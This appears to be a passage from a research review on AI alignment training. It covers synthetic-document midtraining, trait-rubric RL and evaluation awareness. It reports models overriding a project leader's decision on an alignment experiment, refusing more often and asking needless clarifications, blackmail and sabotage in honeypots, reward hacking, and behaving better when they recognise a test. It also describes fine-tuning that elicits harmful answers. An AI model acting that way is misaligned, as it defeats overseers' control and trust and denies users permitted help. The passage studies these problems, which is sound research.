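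To estimate the effect, the researchers looked for patterns of internal activity associated with fiction or testing. For instance, they obtained one pattern by subtracting the model's activity on a sentence about a conversation from its activity on a sentence about a test. They then weakened each pattern in turn while the model responded.

| Test | Responses mentioning a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, awareness weakened | Claude Sonnet 4 |
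|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the training data | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Framing for crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Weakening ten random patterns produced no misaligned actions, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the increase. On the scenarios closest to the training data, the worst of 14 interventions gave a rate nearly as high as Sonnet 4's. Taken alone, that result would mean that most of the apparent improvement there depended on recognising the test, but most of the other interventions gave rates of 5% or less. On research sabotage, most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 remained. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested explains part of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour, but not all of it.

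Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt were harsher, arguing that the model's awareness of being tested seriously undermined Anthropic's alignment tests and that training on such tests seemed to have caused it. Awareness increased over the course of training, which is consistent with their explanation. Anthropic itself wrote that awareness had "largely invalidated" its three honeypot scenarios for Haiku 4.5, and it withheld the full results. Yet Kutasov and colleagues list Haiku 4.5 as the first in a series of models with perfect blackmail scores.

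Claude Opus 4.5 provides a partial test of the explanation. According to Anthropic's system card, its training used dilemmas faced by users and included no prompts resembling honeypots. Compared with Sonnet 4.5, an early version less often mentioned being tested, but the difference had disappeared by the end of training. The developers suspect that teaching the model to consider why someone might have written a prompt also taught it to suspect a test. If so, the kind of training that generalised better also affects the measurements.

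However, awareness seemed to influence Opus 4.5's behaviour less. Weakening it did not change the results on research sabotage and framing, and raised the blackmail rate only slightly. The researchers used different internal patterns from those in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, so the comparison is approximate. They no longer treat the honeypots as their main evidence about this kind of misbehaviour.

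In a later risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned more generally that a test predicts behaviour in new situations less well when it closely resembles the training environments. Anthropic now relies heavily on new scenarios that a model generates for each assessment. This makes it harder to train on the test by accident, but it doesn't stop a model from noticing that a situation is artificial. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, still mentions concerning hints of evaluation awareness.

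### New scenarios and remaining failures

The original scenarios have also become less useful because they are public. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. None of the models chose the harmful action, although some reached the length limit before finishing their answers. The paper calls for harder, less widely known scenarios.

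In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such scenarios. In one, the project leader has overruled an AI agent's objection to an alignment experiment that the agent is helping to run. The table shows how often Claude models changed or blocked the experiment without permission.

| Model | Unauthorised interventions in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 |
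| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |

The Claude models told the team what they had done, which makes these interventions less serious than blackmail or hidden sabotage. But the models still overrode a decision that belonged to the humans in charge. All five models came after Anthropic adopted the improved training, so removing one form of misbehaviour had not made them reliably accept such decisions.

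Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, so these figures don't estimate how often Claude would do this in ordinary use. They also refined the scenario against a few models, including Opus 4.5, which may have affected the ranking. Each model had only 20 runs, and one that never hid its intervention in those runs could still do so up to about 14% of the time.

Other laboratories have yet to show that the advice data works for them. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, using Anthropic's own constitution, training system and tests. They applied the methods to every released Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but those models received many other changes at the same time. The results they report for the experimental models concern misbehaviour, so it remains unclear whether the advice data increases over-refusal or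 reduces capability.

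## Training on documents about intended behaviour before fine-tuning

Claude learned reasons for good behaviour from the chat responses in the difficult-advice data. A developer can also teach these reasons earlier, through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) between pretraining and chat fine-tuning, a stage researchers call midtraining. Chat examples demonstrate good behaviour in a limited number of situations, often without making the reason for it clear. If the model has already learned the intended reason from documents, it may generalise from the examples to new situations in the way the developer wanted. The developer can vary the amounts of documents and chat examples separately, which raises the question of how much of one can replace the other.

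*Alignment Pretraining* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding machine-written articles, papers and stories in which an AI has a chance to do something harmful and declines. These made up about 1% of the training text. In short scenarios with two possible actions, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. It fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions that had no matching documents.

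Using far fewer of these documents, and only late in training, worked almost as well. After SFT and preference tuning, a model trained on 5.5 billion tokens of the documents, spread over the whole of training, chose the bad option in two-option questions 13.2% of the time. A model trained on only 500 million tokens, just before SFT, did so 15.2% of the time. Training on the documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points. The researchers did no RL, and answering two-option questions is very different from acting as an agent with access to a company's email.

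### One set of cheese preferences, two sets of values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about a model spec, the text in which a developer describes how a model should behave and why. In their illustration, every chat example expresses a preference such as cream cheese over Brie. The assistant might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is associated with America, or for no deeper reason. All three explanations fit the examples equally well, so more examples of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

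The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability spec came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

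Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment with six models. They pointed out that documents praising America could make a model more pro-American without changing what it learns from cheese. To separate the two effects, they calculated

interaction = T(both) − T(chat only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how often the model expresses the value. If documents alone add 10 points and cheese conversations alone add 5, the two together must add more than 15 for the interaction to be positive.

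Of the twelve combinations of model and value, six had a clearly positive interaction, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama's interaction was 16 points for pro-American values but slightly negative, and within the noise, for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and trained each version once, but the steering effect still seems to be real in some models and absent in others.

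### Misbehaviour at a simulated company

Li and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, using scenarios in which a model facing replacement can leak information or endanger an employee. In their spec, they explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The chat examples were single exchanges without tools.

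For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on chat examples with written reasoning but no documents. Baines and colleagues later retested the released models, and the table gives both sets of results.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original / retested | Qwen3-32B, original / retested |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% / 67% | 54% / 51% |
| Chat examples with reasoning | 48% / 48% | 14% / 14% |
| Documents, then chat examples with reasoning | 5% / 3% | 7% / 11% |

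Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 produced a modest improvement without the documents and a large one with them. On Qwen3, the chat examples had already removed most of the misbehaviour, and the documents improved the result by a further seven points in the original test and about three in the retest. In both models, documents followed by chat examples without written reasoning also worked better than examples with written reasoning and no documents. This could help developers who monitor a model's reasoning for misbehaviour and would rather not train on it directly.

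The spec's content affected behaviour even with the same amounts of document and chat data. Li and colleagues compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer versions, one explaining the values behind each rule and one adding detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time after training on the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

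In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found that the training also reduced some capability, as the released models scored lower on GPQA. They suspected that the cause was the chat responses, which Claude had written in a style unlike Qwen's. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy, and misbehaviour stayed low. Answers by another Claude model to the same instructions didn't help. When they added Qwen's answers after this training instead, accuracy recovered but some of the misbehaviour returned. They did not test whether the documents themselves reduce capability.

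### How much chat data the documents replaced

Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the chat data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Models trained on the documents misbehaved less at every amount of chat data. With Qwen2.5-32B, they needed about 40 times less chat data to match models that had not trained on the documents. With Qwen3-32B, the reduction was about 60-fold when the chat examples had no written reasoning and about 10-fold when they did.

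These reductions count only chat data, not the 41 million document tokens. Total training falls only if the chat examples removed contain more tokens than the documents add, which depends partly on how many examples a developer would otherwise have used. Going from 80,000 examples to 2,000, a 40-fold reduction, removes 78,000 examples, so total training falls if the average example is longer than about 530 tokens. Going from 12,500 to 1,250, a 10-fold reduction, removes only 11,250, so the average must be above about 3,600 tokens. Writing the documents also takes effort, although a developer can reuse them when the chat data changes.

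With enough reasoning examples, the two Qwen3 curves met near zero. This could happen even if the documents were still just as valuable. Suppose the failure rate without documents is A·n^(−b), with a floor of zero, and the documents are always worth ten times as much chat data. Then

f_documents(n) = f_chat(10n) = 10^(−b) · f_chat(n)

With b = 0.5, the documents divide the failure rate by about 3.2 at every dose. A drop from 30% to 9.5% is easy to see, but a test of ordinary size would miss a drop from 1% to 0.3%. Li and colleagues raise the other possibility, that a large number of reasoning examples teaches the same principles and makes the documents redundant. They say that harder tests are needed.

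The sweep used one training run for each setting, whereas the main results averaged four. Its error bands show variation between test scenarios, not between training runs. Estimates of data savings are especially sensitive to variation between runs, because on a shallow curve a small error in the failure rate produces a large error in the estimated amount of data. With b = 0.25, a 20% error in the failure rate changes the estimated saving by a factor of about two. I trust the finding that documents greatly reduce the chat data needed at low doses, but not the difference between a 40-fold and a 60-fold saving.

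### Stories and constitution documents for Claude

Kutasov and colleagues tried training on documents because they suspected that, in unfamiliar situations, Claude falls back on expectations about AI systems that it learned in pretraining, partly from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in the research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

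To change those expectations, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories in which an AI follows the principles of Claude's constitution. The stories were not written to address blackmail or the other honeypots. After ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots than one trained without the stories. In a larger experiment, training on both stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

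Some of the stories narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or handled criticism calmly. Adding about 12,000 of these stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content caused the reduction, or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked as well.

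Larger document sets were generally associated with less blackmail, and the researchers expect further gains from more data. However, the smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones, so their content varied along with their size. These results are also hard to compare with those for the advice data, which are averages over three honeypots. The document result covers only blackmail, in a model that started with a much higher failure rate.

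The researchers also rewrote the constitution documents as chats in which a user asks about Claude's values. Models learned the facts better from the documents, but the difference between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Even after training on documents, a model could give different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Claude Opus 4.5 still had this gap, so it had learned about a character called Claude without fully adopting that character as its own.

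To test whether the benefit lasts, the team took four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitution documents, and trained all four with RL in environments that reward harmless behaviour. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. But the RL and the documents both promoted harmless behaviour, so this was a fairly easy test.

### OpenAI's reasoning model

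OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a tougher test. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of its o4-mini, on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose good actions. It trained a second copy on documents in which AIs choose bad actions, and a third copy skipped this stage. The documents came from the *Alignment Pretraining* dataset. All three copies then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

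On the dataset's own multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. They were smaller still on the questions without matching documents. On seven chat tests, the good-AI and bad-AI copies mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy with no documents. In one test of concern for human wellbeing, the bad-AI copy did better than the good-AI one. On the tests of agents with tools, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

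OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaving AIs may help a model recognise misbehaviour, making it easier for RL to discourage. This would explain why documents with opposite morals had similar effects, but OpenAI had no direct evidence for it.

One exception was a version of the blackmail scenario, in which the good-AI copy behaved better than the bad-AI copy. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also reported their largest document result on blackmail, so the two companies disagree less about that scenario than about how far the benefit extends.

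### Beliefs that fail to protect a model

Researchers have also tried using documents to prevent emergent misalignment. Learning to reward hack (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading) can make a model misbehave more widely, as training on insecure code can. This may be because the model associates cheating with malicious characters. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, can prevent the wider misbehaviour.

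In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to teach a model the same message before fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The training worked by every measure of belief. The model defended the idea in debate, under hostile instructions and when judging its own hacks.

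They then trained the model with RL on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents made misalignment worse. Inoculation prompts during RL kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

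In a second experiment, 59 million tokens of documents linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't make. After the same RL, the model gave reasons based on consequences much more often, even though the corpus was less than a third the size of the first experiment's. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. They tested one model with LoRA and acknowledge that a larger corpus or full fine-tuning might do better.

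O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, avoided the old association by inventing a new token. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AIs misbehave only in a special mode marked by the new token. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with the new token in its instructions, and tested it without that token. The rate of harmful advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model given the same instructions but no such documents. The rate of misalignment on other subjects was 17%, compared with 41%.

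This supports the distinction between new and existing associations, with some reservations. The method didn't work reliably in either a smaller or a larger model of the same family, and instructions resembling those used in training brought back some of the misbehaviour. Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented more of the harmful advice without documents. *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that its documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment.

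### The attempt with Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind adapted the Li and Kutasov methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Its researchers listed the traits they wanted, generated documents describing a Gemini with those traits, and then fine-tuned the model on chat responses that demonstrated them. They tested it on scenarios unlike the chat data, including a version of the agentic misalignment test and long conversations with a simulated user who has delusions.

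Chat fine-tuning improved results on all four alignment tests. Training on documents helped on most of them, often adding to the benefit of the chat data. Scores for general chat and coding stayed roughly flat. This is a partial replication because the documents helped less consistently than the chat data.

The team spent weeks without getting a positive result from training on documents, and several attempts badly damaged the model's capabilities. Early models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The researchers think it helped to start from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a chat model, to work out in advance how and why each document would show a trait, and to have a model criticise and rewrite every draft. They made many of these changes together, so they can't say which were necessary.

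They also found that a large set of individually sensible examples can teach a bad habit. Chat data meant to encourage questions about unclear requests produced a model that asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Asking was appropriate in nearly every training example, so the model learned to ask all the time. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped, but more data with the same bias would only strengthen the habit, similar to how refusal data causes over-refusal.

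### What later training does to the effect

Baines and colleagues measured how easily chat data can override what a model learned from documents. They invented a shipping business in which a model assigns crews to voyages, either by a fairness charter or by lowest cost. They first trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter (four passes over 47.5 million). They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both rules lead to the same crew. When the rules later led to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

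Changing 164 of the assignments, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew lowered this to 13%. Training on more documents, up to a billion tokens, made the model only slightly more resistant to the change. In conversation, the altered model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A small number of examples that settle which rule applies can evidently outweigh a great deal of text, at least for an arbitrary rule in an invented business.

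Documents gave more protection when Baines and colleagues added contrary examples to the Li experiment. When they rewrote 2% of the chat responses to violate the spec, the misbehaviour rate of Qwen2.5 trained on the documents rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. With 20% contrary data, the model with documents misbehaved as often as it had before any alignment training.

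Fine-tuning on chat data can also erode what a model learned from documents, even when the two don't contradict each other. In another experiment, documents described "Python 4", a fictional programming language, and the chat examples demonstrated only some of its rules. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air applied four rules that appeared in the documents but never in the chat examples.

| Document tokens | No chat examples | 256 chat examples | 1,024 chat examples |
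|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 41% | 28% | 11% |
| 200 million | 75% | 68% | 50% |

With five times as much document training, the model followed the rules more consistently, but more chat data made it follow them less at both amounts of document training. The model may have learned from the chat examples that Python 4 code doesn't use those rules. Chat data that covers only part of a spec could therefore weaken the model's adherence to the rest.

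Evidence is mixed on whether the benefits of training on documents survive later training on harmless data. de la Fuente and Conmy continued training the released Qwen3 models on the model's own answers to unrelated questions. At the worst point, the version trained only on chat examples had lost 88% of its reduction in misbehaviour, while the version also trained on documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals with about 3,000 documents. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model trained on chat examples, but this advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. The initial gap may be partly due to the amount of training data, because the document model trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the chat model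 on 0.19 million.

### Which differences could explain the split

| Study | Documents | Later training | Result away from the documents' subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Values and their reasons, 41 million tokens | Chat examples of the same values | Large fall in misbehaviour |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution and stories | General chat, then RL for harmlessness | Less blackmail, and the benefit survived RL |
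| Google DeepMind | Traits and their reasons | Chat examples of the same traits | Gains on most tests |
| OpenAI | AIs choosing good actions, 340 million tokens | Reasoning SFT and RL, no safety training | No consistent gain |
| Jose and Stastny | Reward hacking is acceptable, 200 million tokens | RL that rewards hacking | More misalignment |

The split may be due to the later training. The number of document tokens doesn't explain it, since OpenAI used about eight times as many as Li and colleagues. In the three successful cases, the later training supported the documents or was at least compatible with them. OpenAI's reasoning training had a different aim, and Jose and Stastny's RL directly rewarded the behaviour whose effects they were trying to contain. Baines and colleagues have some controlled evidence that the training method matters too. In a Gemma model, charter documents raised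 charter-following by 34 points after SFT on the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 after RL on the same task without written reasoning.

Demonstrations may also matter. Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor chat examples alone came close to the result of using both, and OpenAI's model never saw chat examples of the intended behaviour. In Baines and colleagues' tests, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the charter 65% of the time after training on documents with descriptions and worked examples, 37% when the examples were removed, and 22% with no charter documents. Anthropic's stories contained demonstrations of a kind, which could be why they helped even with general chat data. But OpenAI's documents also showed AIs behaving well, often with their reasons, so demonstrations inside documents can't be sufficient.

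The results also look further apart than they are because the tests differed. Li and colleagues wrote their spec about self-preservation and tested models on the same topic, though in a new format. OpenAI's chat and agent tests covered deception, coding shortcuts and harm to users, and the good-AI documents did help in OpenAI's blackmail scenario.

Nobody has yet separated these explanations. One test would be to put Li and colleagues' models, trained with and without the documents, through OpenAI's reasoning training. If the benefit disappeared, the later RL would be the likely cause. If it lasted, repeating the run without the chat examples would then test whether the documents can work alone.

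## Reinforcement learning on beneficial behaviour in one domain or many

In OpenAI's document experiment, little of the documents' effect was visible after RL with no safety training. Another OpenAI team, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), trained good behaviour during RL instead, without using synthetic documents beforehand. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model improved on most of 53 tests that were separate from this data. A version whose trait data came only from health also improved on most of the tests outside health.

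### Traits, domains and rubrics

The team chose fifteen traits and twelve domains, including health, law, engineering, creative writing, mathematics, national security and AI research. For each conversation, it gave a language model a description of one trait and one domain, and the model generated a realistic situation with competing interests, factual uncertainty or a manipulative user.

Each conversation has its own rubric, a short list of things a good response should do or avoid. In one example, a user writing about curcumin for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier. Under the rubric, the assistant should retract the claim clearly, invent no citations, distinguish the evidence on Crohn's from that on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims the user can check. RL then makes responses that satisfy the rubric more likely.

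The team trained on all fifteen traits and scored seven of them on new conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Trait | What the model should do | Standard RL | With 5% trait data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Claim no more than the evidence supports | 0.371 | 0.542 |
| Metacognitive transparency | Show its assumptions, doubts and corrections | 0.323 | 0.467 |
| Corrigibility | Accept correction, oversight and shutdown | 0.264 | 0.468 |
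| Downside-aware planning | Spot hazards early and prefer reversible steps | 0.372 | 0.576 |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protect the weaker party | 0.499 | 0.724 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Prefer open criteria to prestige or dominance | 0.515 | 0.752 |
| Universalizable fairness | Apply standards that would still look fair with the parties swapped | 0.532 | 0.764 |

The other eight traits are protecting people's safety and dignity, weighing delayed effects, respecting rules and limits of authority, reading the user's situation, handling conflict calmly, fitting useful content into a short answer, taking initiative in small reviewable steps, and exploring options before settling on one. Several of these are closer to ordinary helpfulness than to safety. The data therefore target a general character, rather than the single fault that a set of refusals would target.

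### Results on 53 separate tests

The comparison model started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of RL compute, but trained only on standard data. The 53 tests cover deception, reward hacking, harmful requests and health, among other subjects. Some came from outside developers and others from OpenAI. Members of the team had helped write at least two of the health tests, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional.

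The model with trait data did better on 44 of the 53 tests, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. With so many tests, a few would look significant by chance, so Jagadeesh and colleagues applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives. Thirty improvements and three regressions remained significant.

The paper doesn't name the three tests that got worse. None were among the ten health and mental-health tests, where the model improved on nine and didn't get significantly worse on any. If the team used the usual 5% threshold, fewer than two of the 33 significant results should be false positives on average, so at least one of the regressions is probably real. A developer can't judge how serious a regression is without knowing which behaviour got worse.

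Some of the gain came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, from 7% to 40% on a test of emotional reliance, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The paper does not mention any over-refusal benchmark such as XSTest.

To check whether refusals explained the improvement, the team compared only the prompts that both models had answered. The model trained with trait data scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 11 points. The average gain was 20 points on the team's own seven trait tests, but only about 6 points on the other thirteen. On three tests of deception and scheming, the differences ranged from −0.3 to +1.1 points. The comparison leaves out any prompt where that model refused and the other one misbehaved, so it understates the gain if those refusals were appropriate.

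The model might also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests use data from real conversations, which should make them harder to recognise. The model did better on 14 of them, with an average gain of 3.6 points. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. Real conversations may instead leave less room for improvement, but 3.6 points is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

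### Trait data from health alone

The multi-domain data includes conversations about AI research and oversight, which are fairly close to some of the alignment tests. In a stricter experiment, the team drew the whole 5% from the health domain. If the twelve domains had equal shares in the original mixture, this meant about twelve times as much health data for the same total.

The health-only model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Fourteen of the improvements and one regression were significant, and the average gain was 11.3 points. The paper doesn't name this regression either. It gives exact scores for four tests, with higher scores meaning better behaviour.

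| Test | Standard RL | 5% health trait data | Gain in points | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 26.4 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 6.8 | Yes |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | 4.3 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 3.7 | No (p = 0.27) |

The last test comes from the study that first described emergent misalignment, so it is the most direct test of the beneficial counterpart the team was looking for. Its result is also the only one in the table that could easily be due to chance. The model already scored 0.840 on this test, so it had much less room to improve than on the coding tasks.

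The 11.3-point and 9.1-point averages cover different sets of tests, so the higher average isn't evidence that health data works better than mixed data. The 19 tests also overlap, since at least three of them measure reward hacking in code.

In the reverse experiment, the team removed all health and science conversations from the trait data. The model still improved on health and mental-health tests about as much as the model trained on all twelve domains did, so good behaviour transferred into health as well as out of it. But the health conversations were narrow in subject, not in the traits they covered. Retracting an invented clinical trial and admitting that a coding task has no honest solution both require honesty, so the model may only have needed to apply a familiar trait to a new subject.

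### The same conversations with a different reward

The trait data changed both the training conversations and the behaviour being rewarded. To separate the two effects, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, whereas the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven.

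This rules out several simpler explanations. Neither practice on difficult dilemmas nor having 5% less standard data was enough to produce the gains. Extra RL can't explain them either, because both models had the same amount.

The control doesn't show that the fifteen traits were the important part of the reward. The original rubrics listed specific requirements for each conversation, and the control's general helpfulness score may give the model much less information about how to improve. A control with equally detailed rubrics for something else, such as accuracy or clarity, would show whether the gains depend on the traits or on the detail.

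Results from a similar method at Apple suggest that the detail of the reward matters. In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 3.6-27B wrote its own dilemmas and rubrics from a model spec, then judged its own answers during RL. Rewarding only agreement with the spec raised the model's score for carrying out harmful tasks with tools from 22.6 to 26.7. Using only task-specific rubrics lowered it to 16.1 but made little difference to blackmail and similar misbehaviour. Multiplying the two rewards improved both kinds of behaviour.

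Rubrics can also reward answers that only look better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with medical and scientific rubrics. A judge that didn't see the rubrics rated the trained model's answers as more complete than the original model's, but worse on factual correctness and safety. OpenAI's results are less vulnerable to this problem because many of the 53 tests used other graders, and the health gains were largest on measures such as factual accuracy and avoiding errors.

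### How strong is the evidence for a shared cause?

If one underlying tendency affects many kinds of behaviour, models that do well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. OpenAI checked this with 13 of its models and 33 tests. For each pair of tests, it calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

The average correlation was 0.107. Shuffling the scores at random gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of trials, so the relationship is real but weak. Even tests of the same fault weren't always strongly correlated. The paper gives the example of EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure reward hacking.

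The team also looked for the weighted combination of test scores that best captures the differences between models. This first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with the 15.3% to 20.8% expected from random data with so few models. Removing the part of each score that general capability could predict lowered the average correlation to 0.063, but the first component still explained 28.8% of the variance.

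When one test was left out, a component built from the other tests partly predicted how the models ranked on it, with an average correlation of 0.288. But all 13 models came from OpenAI, which could have improved honesty, refusals and coding behaviour separately between releases, and the scores would still have risen together. The correlations therefore don't establish a common cause inside the models.

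The health-only experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect, but it doesn't show whether one tendency changed or several related ones did. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined this more closely by training Olmo and Qwen base models on one value at a time and testing them on 66 values from Claude's constitution.

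They then tried to predict which values would transfer to which. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted transfer, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity while it applied the values predicted transfer better, with a correlation of 0.45, where the maximum for any measure of this type was 0.89. Transfer therefore depended partly on which two values were involved, which is more consistent with several groups of related behaviours than with a single alignment factor.

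The evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger for bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that misalignment from four unrelated domains used the same small set of internal directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Blocking those directions during harmful fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Good behaviour may work the same way, but OpenAI didn't run a comparable test on the model trained with trait data.

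### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

OpenAI next tried to make the improved model misbehave. In one experiment, the researchers added instructions to play a harmful character and measured the average score on five health and mental-health tests.

| Added instructions | Standard RL | With 5% trait data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give misleading medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
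| Give disallowed mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical instructions lowered the standard model's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. Both models responded about equally to the helpful instructions, so trait training hadn't simply made the model ignore the character it was told to play. The comparison is fair because both models had the same amount of RL, but it uses only two harmful characters and one subject area.

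The fine-tuning experiment has a serious confound. The team trained two models on bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Test | Fall in the model without RL | Fall in the model with trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

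The model with trait data still learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. However, the comparison model had received no RL, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that standard RL might provide the same protection. They had already trained a model with an equal amount of standard RL, and fine-tuning it on the same bad advice would test this possibility.

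Later work found that a different kind of character training gave only limited protection. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI reasoning model, to follow a short constitution through documents, chat examples and RL. They then used RL to reward the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the models with character training gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same RL. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same.

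Character training without the rule against harm delayed the learning by about as much. The delay therefore didn't depend on learning that particular rule, and some of it may have come from the additional training itself. Continuing to reward the constitution on other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65%. (Khursheed and colleagues describe the comparison in OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment as having equal compute, which is incorrect.)

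### Capability checks and repeat runs

OpenAI found no loss of capability on the four tests it reports.

| Test | Standard RL | With 5% trait data | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 76.2% | 2.2 to 7.1 |
| HMMT, competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% | −1.1 to 10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% | 4.8 to 9.4 |
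| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | −3.5 to 5.9 |

Two of these gains are clearly larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. The seven-point gain in software engineering is surprising, because conversations about honesty and fairness replaced standard training data. Some of the traits, such as careful planning, might help with programming. Two RL runs can also differ in ability by chance, and the paper's intervals don't include that variation.

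The same uncertainty applies to the alignment gains, because the paper doesn't report repeating any of its runs. It is reassuring, though, that three separate runs with trait rewards produced broad improvements, while the run with the generic reward stayed close to the standard model.

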